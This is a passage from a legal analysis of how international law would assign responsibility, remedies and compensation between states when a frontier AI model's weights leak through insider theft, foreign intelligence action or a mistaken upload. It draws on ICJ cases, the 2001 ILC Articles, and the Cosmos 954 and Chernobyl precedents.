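Suppose that an engineer with lawful access copies the weights and sells them to the criminals. RAND includes insiders in its threat model only from SL3, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A law that required only ordinary computer security would therefore fail to cover this theft. Weights are easier to guard than know-how because they are stored in files that a firm can secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on some technical methods in a brief conversation.

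Before the theft, A should have required developers to limit who could access the weights and to have a second person approve sensitive operations. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A tribunal should probably leave such choices to A, provided that A did make a choice. A should also have made sure that its employment and privacy laws allowed the checks it expected developers to carry out.

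Mint reports that an American advocacy group wants closer scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. A rule based on nationality would be a poor substitute for controlling access, because the engineer in the scenario could just as easily be a citizen of A who is in debt.

During the theft, an alarm at the developer has to reach someone in government who can act. Police should first make sure that no copy of the weights can leave, even though they often prefer to watch a suspect and collect evidence. Afterwards, A should seize the engineer's devices, trace the buyer and find out whether the buyer has resold the weights. B would have a good claim if A's rules didn't cover insiders or if A never enforced its rules. If A required SL3 and checked compliance, a theft by a clever engineer would not by itself show a breach.

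### A mistaken upload

In the last version, the developer publishes an update to a software tool and includes the weights by mistake, and the criminals download them along with thousands of other people. This is the easiest leak to prevent. The developer can keep the weights away from the systems that publish software, block very large files automatically and require a second employee to approve each release. A should have required such precautions and checked that they worked. Because they are so easy to take, a tribunal would be less willing to excuse A if it had required none, though the employee's mistake would still not be an act of A.

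State A can do more during this leak than during the others because the file is on a known website. State A should have the legal power to order emergency removal and an official who can use that power at any hour. If the website is abroad, State A needs to know whom to call in that country. The website's logs may show who downloaded the file, and police can approach those people before they share it. These steps become much less useful once users exchange the file among themselves.

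After that, A should focus on likely victims and on the computing power that criminals need to run the model. It could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, to keep records, and to suspend customers who attack others. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes measures like these as a way for a state to carry out its due diligence.

### Telling other states

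None of the reporting rules above clearly obliges A to tell B anything. Under those rules, the developer reports to a public authority, which may keep the report to itself. The duty to warn from *Corfu Channel* would fill part of this gap, as would the duty to give emergency warnings in the 2001 articles on prevention, applied by analogy. Article 17 requires the state of origin to send the warning by the quickest means it has, with all relevant and available information, and Article 16 requires contingency plans.

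A should give notice once it has good reason to believe a copy of the weights has leaked, without waiting for proof. A delay like OpenAI's in telling Australia about the Medicare breach might leave B's hospitals no time to prepare. Since 2024 the United Nations has maintained a directory of government contacts for serious computer incidents, so A could not easily claim it did not know whom to contact.

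A useful notice would describe what the model can do, whether the copy seems complete and how defenders might recognise its use. It should list the software flaws the developer found with the model, at least after the software's makers have had a chance to prepare fixes. A could also ask the developer to let B's security teams use the original model to search their own systems. A may withhold how the thief got in until the developer has closed the gap.

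How widely A should give notice depends on how the weights leaked. After a mistaken upload, a public warning reveals little that criminals do not already know. After a theft with a single known buyer, the same warning might attract more buyers, so a confidential message to other governments' cybersecurity agencies would be better. A could justify waiting a few days for an arrest that might recover the only copy, but not once it had reason to think that others had the weights.

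B's claim over notification is separate from its claim over the leak. Even if A could not have stopped C's intelligence service, it could still have warned B. B's hospitals could then have made offline copies of their records, and its banks could have delayed large transfers.

### That no firm could have stopped the thief

A will probably argue first that the thief was too skilled to stop. This defence is strongest when the thief is a leading intelligence service, since SL5 security does not yet exist, but A would have to support it with evidence about the attack. If C's service got in with a stolen password and no second check was required, its other abilities would be irrelevant.

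The defence is also inconsistent with an obligation of conduct. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice held that a state could not avoid a finding of breach by showing that its best efforts would have failed. But the Court refused compensation because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that proper efforts would have prevented the killings. By analogy, A would breach its duty if it required no security at all, even if C would have succeeded anyway, but B might receive no compensation for the attacks.

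B could also use the defence against A. If A knew that no firm could protect such a model from C, B could ask why A let the developer keep the weights on connected systems. International law allows many dangerous activities and does not require A to ban frontier models, but A would have to show that it had considered safer arrangements, such as offline storage or fewer copies.

### That State A lacked the capacity

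Lack of capacity excuses a state more readily in some settings than in others. In its 2005 judgment in a case between the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice declined to hold the Congo, formerly Zaire, responsible for tolerating rebels in a remote border area that it could not control. A poor country with one foreign data centre might similarly argue that it had no engineers who could judge the developer's security.

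The comparison is imperfect, because Zaire had not invited the rebels, whereas State A chose to host the data centre and probably hoped for tax revenue and jobs. A could have made the developer pay for an independent audit, asked a richer state for help or refused permission to store covered weights there. These steps require few experts, so the defence should succeed mainly for measures beyond A's capacity, such as detecting a foreign intelligence service.

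A rich state that had experts but no legal power to inspect the company could not claim that it lacked capacity, because its legislature could have granted that power and a state cannot rely on gaps in its own law.

### That State A lets developers publish similar weights

As its last defence, A might argue that it isn't careless to lose weights that the developer could lawfully have published. Many governments allow publication, and in July 2026, according to CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit it, partly because defenders need capable models too.

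A state that lets developers publish model weights may still be expected to require protection against theft, partly because publication can include safeguards that a leak does not. A developer can test a model first, remove dangerous abilities, warn software makers and decide against release if the results are bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and that stolen weights might circulate without any of the usual mitigations. The state may also permit publication for reasons unrelated to theft, such as protecting speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether American law protects weights as speech. Even if it does, a developer's freedom to publish its weights does not give a thief a right to take them, or prevent the state from requiring the developer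 to secure them.

The defence is much stronger if equally capable weights were already public. RAND accepts that securing particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it, and the exemption in the European Code follows the same logic. A could not be expected to guard the developer's copy closely when the criminals could have obtained an equivalent from a public website, perhaps in a country that A does not control. But A regulated these weights because of their capabilities, so if it let another developer publish weights with the same capabilities, B could argue that A was careless both in allowing that publication and in failing to prevent the leak.

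A defence that a similar model had already been published would need proof that the two models were similar. Models with close scores on general tests may differ greatly in their ability to break into a hospital network, and the published model may need expert help where the leaked one works almost alone. The tribunal could have independent experts run both models against copies of the systems that the criminals attacked. If only the leaked model got in, the defence would fail.

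## Remedies when the copies cannot be recalled

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, and a tribunal finds that State A was careless because it regulated the model but never checked how the developer stored the weights. The 2001 Articles on state responsibility require A to end the breach and make reparation for the injury to State B, but A cannot bring back every copy. B will therefore mostly seek compensation, for which it must show that A's failure caused the harm. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated that requirement very differently in two cases about failures to prevent violence.

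### Ending the breach

Article 30 requires a responsible state to stop a wrongful act that is still going on and, if the circumstances call for it, to offer assurances and guarantees that it will not repeat the act. B's complaint is about A's supervision, which may be as lax after the theft as before. If the developer keeps its next model on the same servers and A still never inspects them, the breach continues even though the theft is over, and B can, without having to prove any damage, demand that A end it. The circulation of the stolen copies, however, looks like a continuing effect, which the International Law Commission distinguishes from a continuing breach.

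Guarantees of non-repetition are harder to obtain. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court saw no special reason to order them. In *LaGrand* (2001), Germany sued the United States over two German brothers whom Arizona had executed without telling them in time of their right to consular help. The Court held that an apology would not be enough in such cases, but accepted an American programme for informing and training officials as the general assurance Germany wanted. A similar assurance about weights could commit A to security rules, regular inspections and prompt notice to other governments. B would have a better case for it if A had changed nothing after an earlier leak.

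### What restitution can still do

Under Article 31, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury it caused. Under Article 34, reparation takes the form of restitution, compensation and satisfaction, alone or combined. The International Court of Justice treated Article 31 as customary law in *Armed Activities* (2022), its judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the war of 1998 to 2003.

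Restitution comes first. Article 35 requires the state to restore the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. A cannot recall every copy of the leaked weights, but it still owes whatever restitution remains possible. A's police can seize and wipe the copies they find in A. Its courts can order websites to remove the file, and its prosecutors can ask other countries to do the same. If the criminals moved money from B's banks into accounts in A, A can return it.

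Deleting a copy achieves less the further the weights have spread. Wiping a single buyer's computer might end the danger if the police find it within days, but wiping one of 10,000 downloads would achieve almost nothing. A tribunal should therefore order A to delete the copies within its reach and to pursue the others through foreign authorities.

A could also help B defend itself by giving B's security teams access to the original model and arranging for the developer's engineers to repair the flaws those teams find. The ICJ's predecessor held in the *Chorzów Factory* case in 1928 that reparation must "as far as possible" wipe out the consequences of an unlawful act, so this help may still qualify even though it would not strictly restore the earlier situation. Article 43 also lets an injured state say what form of reparation it wants. But no court appears to have ordered anything like this,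 and judges would hesitate to make a private company work for a foreign government. Litigation can also take decades. The Congo sued Uganda in 1999 and learned the amount of its compensation in 2022. Since the help is most useful in the first weeks, B would do better to negotiate for it immediately.

### Compensation and satisfaction

Article 36 covers any damage that can be assessed in money and that restitution has not made good, including lost profits if the claimant proves them. B could claim for rebuilding hospital systems, treating injured patients, supporting the families of those who died and replacing the stolen money. It could probably recover some of its emergency costs too. In 2018, the ICJ let Costa Rica recover certain monitoring and repair costs after Nicaragua damaged its wetlands, but not the ordinary salaries of Costa Rican officials. Under that approach, B could recover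 the cost of outside security contractors but not of staff it would have paid anyway.

B would probably not be compensated for wider economic losses from the attacks, such as those caused by slower growth or weaker confidence in its banks. The Trail Smelter arbitrators refused to compensate shopkeepers whose customers had become poorer. The Congo claimed $5.7 billion from Uganda for macroeconomic damage and received none of it, because it had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain link between the damage and Uganda's conduct.

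B's lawyers would have few awards to work from. Paparinskis (2024), in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, points out that the ICJ awarded compensation only once in the twentieth century, in *Corfu Channel*, and counts three awards since. Those three range from $95,000, for a Guinean businessman whom the Congo had detained and expelled, to $325 million, which Uganda had to pay. Shao, in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, calls the general rules on compensation "strikingly thin and abstract".

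Under Article 37, satisfaction is for injury that restitution and compensation cannot make good. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, and it must not humiliate the responsible state. Foster, writing about the 2025 climate opinion, adds public statements and a court's formal declaration to these forms. An acknowledgement could have practical value after a leak, because if A published the results of a proper inquiry, other states would learn which model had leaked and what it could do. But B would probably not receive money for the affront to its sovereignty. The Congo asked for $100 million for its non-material harm as a state and $25 million for a reconciliation fund, and the Court rejected both.

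### Srebrenica and the missing causal link

*World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that Bosnian Serb forces murdered over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995. In 2007 the ICJ declined to attribute the killings to Serbia but held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent them. Serbia had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, had considerable influence over its leaders and had done nothing to restrain them.

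Bosnia still received no compensation. The Court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. Because the breach was a failure to prevent genocide, the Court could award compensation only if it concluded with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. Serbia could have pressured the Bosnian Serb leaders, but nobody had shown that the pressure would have worked. The Court therefore treated its declaration of the breach as satisfaction. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* notes that Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money, which makes the refusal a slightly weaker precedent.

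The Court's one practical order was for Serbia to immediately hand over people accused of genocide to the international criminal tribunal in The Hague. Serbia was still failing to do this, so it could end that breach even though no remedy could undo the killings at Srebrenica.

When model weights are stolen, the more skilled the thief, the harder it is for B to meet this test, because B must prove that better security would have kept the thief out. B is therefore least likely to be compensated for thefts by foreign intelligence services, against which it most needs protection. Causation would be easier to prove for some weight leaks than it was for Serbia's influence, though. If the developer's logs show that a second login check would have stopped the thief, B could come close to certainty.

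### Ituri and the reversed burden

Fifteen years later the Court made it easier for a claimant to obtain reparation. Ugandan forces had occupied Ituri, a district in the north-east of the Congo, where rebel groups also killed and looted. The Court had found in 2005 that Uganda, as the occupying power, had failed in its duty of vigilance over those groups. In its 2022 judgment it therefore held that Uganda owed reparation for an injury in Ituri unless Uganda proved that its failure had not caused the injury.

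Relying on the Bosnian case, Uganda argued that the violence would have occurred anyway. The International Court of Justice rejected the comparison because the Bosnian case did not concern an occupation. It also recalled that in 2007 it had considered only the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent and had not set a rule for every duty of prevention. B could cite this passage to argue that the strict test need not apply to leaks of weights.

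Outside Ituri, the burden of proof remained on the Congo, as is ordinarily the case. Uganda owed nothing for the acts of rebel groups there that it neither controlled nor had a duty to supervise. The Congo also claimed 45 per cent of certain damage with several causes, a figure based on the share of its territory under Ugandan influence. The Court found no basis in law or fact for this percentage, but added that the existence of other causes did not release Uganda from its own obligation.

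B would also want the burden of proof reversed. It could argue that A controlled its own territory at least as fully as Uganda controlled Ituri, and that A and the developer hold the evidence. The Court accepts that a claimant's burden can be lighter if the other side is better placed to establish a fact. But the Court tied the reversal to occupation, and the injuries in Ituri happened inside the area that Uganda controlled, whereas B's hospitals are outside A's control. A tribunal might compromise by requiring A to explain why the theft would have happened anyway, while leaving B to prove that the thief's customers used the stolen model and that this use caused the losses. This division seems fair, but neither judgment provides for it.

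Once it had found a causal link, the Court was flexible about the amount of compensation. The Congo did not have to identify every victim or every destroyed building. The Court could award a global sum, meaning a single figure for a whole category of damage, if the evidence left no doubt that the wrongful act had caused injury but did not allow a precise valuation. The sum had to fall within the range the evidence indicated, and the Court could consider fairness. It awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. According to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, Uganda had to pay in five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026.

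The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion and received less than 3 per cent of that. It had claimed for the deaths of 180,000 civilians, but the Court estimated that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. B could seek a global sum for the many clinics and account holders who kept poor records of their losses, but it would have to expect a cautious figure.

### The causal test after the climate opinion

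In the climate opinion, the ICJ kept the requirement of a sufficiently direct and certain causal link and considered it flexible enough for climate change. A claimant must first connect a particular event, such as a flood, to human-caused climate change, and may rely on science to do so. It must then show how far the damage is attributable to a particular state, which depends on the facts of each case. Similarly, B would need computer specialists to show that the attackers used and needed the leaked model, and would then have to connect the leak to A's lack of supervision.

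Lawyers also distinguish factual causation, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the breach, from legal causation, which asks whether the harm is close enough to the breach for the state to be responsible for it. Marques, writing about states that use AI in cyber operations, argues that outsiders who exploit well-known weaknesses in an AI system do not normally break the chain of causation between the state's conduct and the harm. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break it. The argument does not fully apply to State A, which has not used the model itself, but A could hardly claim that criminal use of dangerous weights was unforeseeable.

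The International Law Commission started to look at these questions in 2025, when it added compensation to its programme. Its special rapporteur, Paparinskis, delivered his first report (A/CN.4/793) in March 2026. The report examines the scope and legal status of Article 36, reviews judicial decisions and identifies questions for later study (International Law Commission, 2026). The Commission has not adopted any rules on the topic.

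Commission members disagree about whether the required causal link should depend on which obligation the state breached. In his 2024 proposal, Paparinskis assumed that the rules on reparation apply in the same way to every obligation unless a special rule provides otherwise. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026), Oyarzábal disagreed, citing the ICJ's view that the required link may vary with the rule breached and the nature of the injury. He also cited the Commission's 2001 commentary, under which it matters whether the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

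B's claim would be stronger if Oyarzábal's view prevails. If A's duty was to keep dangerous weights from criminals, the criminals' attacks are the harm that duty was meant to prevent, and a tribunal would have good reason not to treat their choices as breaking the causal chain. Oyarzábal also doubted that choosing one verbal formula would help much, noting that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had found that the choice often made no difference to the result.

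### A worked example

An invented case shows how much depends on the tribunal's approach to causation. Suppose attacks with the leaked model cost B $600 million. Another developer then publishes an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) that is just as good at breaking into networks, and further attacks with the leaked model cost B another $900 million. Both figures include only losses the tribunal accepts as results of those attacks.

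Suppose also that the chance of someone stealing the weights was 40% under A's lax supervision and would have been 10% under diligent supervision. Of 100 developers in this position, 40 would lose their weights under lax supervision and ten under diligent supervision. If those ten would have lost their weights either way, lax supervision accounts for the other 30 thefts. So if a theft has occurred, the probability that A's breach caused it is 30/40, or 75%.

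A tribunal could treat that 75% in three ways:

| Approach to causation | Award if damage counts only until the open model appears | Award if all the damage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Full compensation if the breach probably caused the theft | $600 million | $1,500 million |
| Compensation in proportion to the probability | $450 million | $1,125 million |
| Compensation only if causation is nearly certain | Nothing | Nothing |

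The bottom row follows a strict reading of the Bosnian case, since a one-in-four chance that the theft would have happened anyway leaves considerable doubt. Many national courts would reach the result in the top row in an ordinary negligence claim. A tribunal would probably reach it too if it reversed the burden of proof, as in Ituri, because A could not prove that the theft would have happened anyway.

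Full compensation is all or nothing, with the threshold at a 50% probability of causation. If the thief was an intelligence service and diligence would have cut the risk only from 40% to 30%, the probability of causation falls to 25%. B would then receive nothing under the full approach and $150 million under the proportional one. In closer cases, the parties would fight hard over whether the probability was slightly above or below 50%, although no expert could estimate the risk of theft that precisely.

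Proportional awards avoid this and produce the right total over many cases. If the 40 developers that lost their weights were in 40 different states and each theft cost $600 million, the breaches would have caused 30 of the thefts and $18 billion in damage. Forty awards of $450 million also come to $18 billion. Full compensation would make the states pay $24 billion, while under the strict approach they would pay nothing and could neglect security with no consequence beyond a declaration. The objection is that each proportional award is wrong, because thirty victims receive too little and ten states pay for thefts they could not have prevented.

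There is little legal support for proportional awards. Some investment tribunals have compensated companies for a lost chance of profit. In the closest example from *Armed Activities*, the International Court of Justice described claims bodies that accepted weaker proof from large groups of victims and reduced the awards to reflect the uncertainty, but those reductions mostly concerned the extent of the damage. The Court rejected the Congo's 45 per cent, which suggests that B's percentages would need evidence such as security tests of comparable firms. A tribunal persuaded by the 75 per cent might prefer to award a rounded global sum without presenting it as a calculation.

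### When the damage stops counting

A would argue that the $900 million should be excluded because, once the open model was available, the criminals could have used it to do the same harm, so the leak no longer made B worse off. B would reply that the criminals did not use the open model, and that the leaked copy caused all of the damage.

B describes the events correctly, but that does not settle what full reparation requires. Reparation is supposed to put B where it would have been without the breach, and even then B might have faced attacks with the open model. The tribunal should therefore consider whether these criminals would have used the open model instead. The open model may have needed better hardware or more skill, or its developer may have trained it to refuse such requests. The leak may even have hastened the open model's release, if its developer learned from the stolen weights.

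Some later losses clearly belong to the earlier period. If $200 million of the $900 million was the cost of rebuilding hospitals that the criminals had broken into before the open model was published, that model could not have caused this cost. The tribunal would then count $800 million, and the proportional award would rise from $450 million to $600 million.

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones could change the result much more. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research organisation Epoch AI put the gap at about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. Suppose B's $1,500 million of losses accrued evenly over 15 months, so that the $600 million corresponds to six months. The proportional award would be $225 million if the open model had appeared after three months and $900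 million if it had appeared after a year.

These estimates measure the gap from the closed model's release, but the theft may come later. If the thief took the weights three months after release, a three-month gap would leave no period for which A had to pay, and a one-year gap would leave nine months and a proportional award of $675 million. The period would also have to be measured differently for a model that the developer never released. Both estimates are at least a year old and concern general ability, which may be a poor guide to skill at attacking hospitals.

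By the time of a judgment, the tribunal could test the models that had appeared instead of relying on an average. The estimates would be more useful in an early settlement, when A and B have to guess how long the stolen model will remain exceptional. A would then cite the shortest estimate and B the longest.

### Victims who left the door open

Under Article 39, a tribunal must take account of negligence that contributed to the injury, whether by the injured state or by any person or entity for whom that state seeks reparation. A could therefore point to the hospitals' failures as well as the government's. If the hospitals had ignored an available software update for months and the tribunal reduced the award by a fifth, the proportional figure of $450 million would fall to $360 million.

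The reduction in compensation should depend on what the hospitals could have known. A model that finds new software flaws can be used to breach a hospital's systems even if the hospital has installed every update. If State A kept the leak secret, it could hardly blame State B's hospitals for not preparing for it. After a warning, B would be expected to limit its losses and could not recover compensation for damage it could reasonably have avoided. A prompt warning would therefore reduce both the harm to B's patients and the compensation A owes.

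### When another state stole the weights

If State C's intelligence service took the weights and passed them to the criminals, C may be responsible too. A and C would have committed separate wrongful acts, A by neglecting to prevent the theft and C perhaps by giving the model to criminals, so each would answer for its own conduct. Article 47 instead covers several states responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may then invoke the responsibility of each but may not recover more than its total damage, and a state that pays may seek a contribution from the others.

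It is less clear whether A would owe the whole loss or only a share. The International Court of Justice said in 2022 that a single actor may sometimes have to make full reparation for damage with several causes. It cited *Corfu Channel*, where it had ordered Albania to pay for the whole loss without finding that Albania had laid the mines itself. In other situations, it said, a court should divide responsibility among those who caused the injury. A would want a division because C acted deliberately, while B would want full reparation from A because C would probably deny the theft and refuse to pay.

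B's case is stronger because A's neglect and C's theft led to a single loss that cannot be divided. But in Corfu Channel, Albania knew about the mines and stayed silent, which is worse than failing to inspect a company. A tribunal could reasonably hold A liable for the full amount if A's officials watched the theft and did nothing, and for a smaller share if they merely supervised badly.

C's absence could also stop the case. In 1954 the ICJ refused to decide a dispute over Albanian gold because it would first have had to rule on Albania's responsibility, and Albania had not consented. Under this rule, the Monetary Gold principle, the Court cannot decide a case whose very subject matter is an absent state's legal interests. B should therefore plead its case so that the Court can judge A's supervision without deciding who stole the weights. *Corfu Channel* shows that this can work, since the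 Court ruled against Albania without finding who had laid the mines.

### Other injured states and other claimants

A leaked model might harm dozens of countries, and Article 46 lets each injured state bring its own claim, so the total compensation could be enormous. Oyarzábal supports the special rapporteur's idea of a safeguard against crippling compensation, meaning awards so large that a state could no longer meet its people's basic needs. The ICJ did not have to decide the question in Uganda's case because it considered the sum within the country's means. A rich state with a large AI industry would find it hard to invoke such a safeguard, but a small state that only hosted a data centre might need one.

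Oyarzábal also worries that huge awards discourage governments from regulating in the public interest. He has in mind investors' claims against states over their regulations. Large awards over leaked weights would instead encourage regulation, because the state would be paying for its failure to regulate.

Under Article 48, states that suffered no harm may act if A owed its obligation to a group of states to protect a common interest, or to the international community as a whole. They may demand an end to the breach, guarantees against repetition and reparation for the injured states. But Oyarzábal lists as an open question whether an uninjured state may claim compensation on another's behalf. Article 48 would cover a leak only if the duty to guard weights were an obligation of this kind, which is much easier to argue for a model that could help cause a pandemic than for one that could help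 rob banks.

### Finding a court

A court can apply none of this unless A has consented to its jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) calls it a fundamental principle that no state is subject to the Court's jurisdiction without its consent. Bosnia could sue only because the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty. The judges therefore had no power to rule on alleged breaches of other obligations, however serious.

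States can also accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in general, but fewer than half have done so, often with exceptions. The United States, China and France, which all have leading AI developers, have withdrawn their acceptances. If the state responsible for a leak has not accepted jurisdiction, the injured state would have to find a treaty between them that covers the dispute and provides for a court or arbitration, or persuade the responsible state to consent after the leak, as Canada consented to arbitration over the Trail smelter. State immunity would usually prevent the injured state from suing in its own courts.

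If many people were harmed, A and B could agree on a claims commission like the one for Eritrea and Ethiopia. It could handle thousands of small losses, but A would have little reason to agree unless it wanted to repair relations or faced pressure from other governments. B could instead ask the United Nations General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as states did on climate change. The request would need a majority in the Assembly but not A's consent. The opinion could clarify how carefully states must guard weights, but it would not award B any money.

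### Countermeasures

If no court can hear its claim, B may have to rely on pressure. It can always take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as refusing to buy AI services from A's companies. If that fails, the 2001 Articles let an injured state take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the responsible state to make it comply. For example, B might suspend treaty commitments that give A's cloud companies access to its market until A tightens its supervision and negotiates over compensation.

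Before taking countermeasures, B must call on A to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may act urgently to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. B must end them once A complies. B may not use them to punish A's developer, since countermeasures are directed at the responsible state.

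B might want to break into a server in State D and delete the criminals' copy. A's breach would not justify that intrusion, because D was not the state that lost the weights. If D knew about the attacks and refused to stop them, B could try to defend the operation as a countermeasure against D, but B would have to show that D had breached a duty of its own. The ICJ's rejection of British minesweeping in Albanian waters also suggests that judges would be sceptical of self-help.

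A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If a tribunal later decides that A owed B no duty to secure the weights, or that A had done enough to secure them, B will have broken its own obligations without justification and may owe A reparation. No court has yet recognised such a duty, so B's risk is greater than in a dispute over an ordinary treaty breach.

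## Cosmos 954 and what a treaty on weights could add

A treaty could create a duty to guard weights, which no court has yet recognised, or it could make State A pay for a leak even if it breached no duty. States have already accepted liability without breach for satellites. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada could claim compensation without proving that anyone had been careless, and it received C$3 million. The Chernobyl accident did far more damage eight years later, but no state brought an international claim against the Soviet Union.

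### The satellite and the settlement

Cosmos 954 was a naval reconnaissance satellite that carried a small nuclear reactor. It fell out of orbit on 24 January 1978 and left debris across the Northwest Territories and parts of Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canadian and American teams searched until October and recovered radioactive fragments, some of them dangerous. Nobody appears to have been injured, but the operation cost Canada almost C$14 million.

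Canada relied on the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects. Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The Convention does not cap compensation, and the main defence is that the claimant caused the damage itself, intentionally or through gross negligence. Canada therefore did not need to investigate how Soviet engineers had built the satellite.

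In January 1979, a day before the Convention's one-year deadline, Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. The claim covered only the extra costs of the operation, not salaries and equipment Canada would have paid for anyway. Canada also argued that the intrusion had violated its sovereignty, and that absolute liability for space activities had become a general principle of international law. It complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning before the satellite fell and had answered questions about the reactor late and incompletely.

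Canada's claim was difficult because damage was defined as death, injury, impaired health and loss of or damage to property, while most of Canada's bill was for finding debris on empty land. Canada argued reasonably that radioactive material damages property by making land unfit for use, but no tribunal ever tested the argument. In a protocol of 2 April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent. The protocol contained no admission of liability and did not settle whether search costs count as damage.

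The payment is therefore weak evidence of a customary rule, since a government may pay simply to end a dispute. It does show that a clear treaty can help settle a claim without a court. The Convention provides for a claims commission, whose award is binding only if the parties have agreed that it will be, but Canada received payment without having to request one.

A treaty on weights could borrow the Convention's definition of a launching state, which covers any state that launches an object or procures its launch, and any state whose territory or facility is used. The victim may recover the full sum from any of them. A similar definition could cover both the state where a developer has its headquarters and the state where a customer keeps a copy, so that after a leak like Miqu's, neither could avoid a claim by blaming the other.

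The 1972 Liability Convention's definition of damage would need more revision. Suppose state A warns state B of a leak, and B's hospitals spend $50 million repairing their software before anyone attacks them. Like Canada, B has paid to limit a danger that came from abroad. But if the treaty copied the 1972 wording, B would have a weaker claim than Canada did, because B's property is intact. The Convention also covers damage caused by the space object itself, so a clause on weights would have to cover harm that a third party chooses to do with the leaked copy.

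### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Governments across Europe restricted food sales, and West Germany and Britain compensated their own farmers. Some governments considered claims against the Soviet Union, but none brought one. The Soviet Union offered no compensation and questioned whether the food restrictions had been necessary.

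No nuclear liability treaty bound the Soviet Union, which had joined neither the Paris Convention of 1960 nor the Vienna Convention of 1963. A claimant would have had to prove a breach of customary law when the standard of care for reactors was unsettled. Several of the injured states also ran reactors and had reason to fear that a claim would set a precedent that could be used against them.

Soviet membership would probably have done little for the victims. Both conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without fault and, with few exceptions, nobody else. This rule, called channelling, gives victims a single defendant but protects a supplier whose faulty part caused the accident. In exchange, the conventions limit the time for claims, allow a cap on liability, and normally require victims to sue in the state where the plant stands. The original Vienna Convention let states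 set the cap as low as $5 million, at the dollar's 1963 gold value.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the larger sums now available under the Paris system. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state where the plant is located at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more. These minimums total €1.5 billion, which would still cover only a small part of the damage from an accident like Chernobyl.

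The nuclear conventions address theft, which the space convention does not. The Vienna Convention as adopted in 1963 allowed claims for damage from stolen nuclear material for up to 20 years after the theft. An operator could thus be liable for damage from material it no longer controlled, and a developer likewise no longer controls weights that have leaked. Tran reports that the 2004 revision of the Paris Convention ruled out an exemption for armed conflict, but Article 9 still excuses the operator for damage directly due to armed conflict or civil war. It does not excuse the operator for terrorism. A treaty on weights would have to settle whether to excuse a developer when a foreign intelligence service steals its weights.

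States agreed on rules for notification much faster than on rules for liability. Five months after the accident, they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to inform others at once of an accident that may release significant radiation across its borders. They took until 1988 to link the Paris and Vienna liability systems, and until 1997 to substantially raise the minimum liability under the Vienna system. A duty to notify may also be the easiest part of a treaty on weights to obtain.

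### The Commission's 2006 principles

In 2006 the International Law Commission completed its work on dangerous but lawful activities with draft principles on the allocation of loss. Under these, states should ensure that victims of transboundary damage receive prompt and adequate compensation. Each state should make the operator, or where appropriate someone else, liable without proof of fault, require insurance or other financial security, and ensure that more money is available if that runs out. The principles count the cost of reasonable response measures as damage, a rule that would have helped Canada and would help B's hospitals.

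The principles use "should" throughout and are not binding. Their scope follows the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, so B would again have to show that the danger came from the physical consequences of the activity. They also define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident causing the damage occurs. That is the developer if the incident is the theft of the weights, but the criminal, who will not be insured, if it is the attack on the hospital. A treaty on weights could avoid this uncertainty by defining the operator as whoever held the weights immediately before they leaked.

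### What the AI treaty drafts provide

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), addresses a different danger, that of someone building AI that could destroy humanity. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prevent this by banning very large training runs, placing most AI chips in monitored facilities and restricting some research.

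None of the first ten articles requires a state to make developers secure trained weights, and none provides for compensation between states. Article I refers disputes to a later article and mentions "protective actions" against violations. B could try to argue that A had permitted an activity that advanced superintelligence when it failed to guard a model, but that reading would be strained if the thief only wanted to rob banks.

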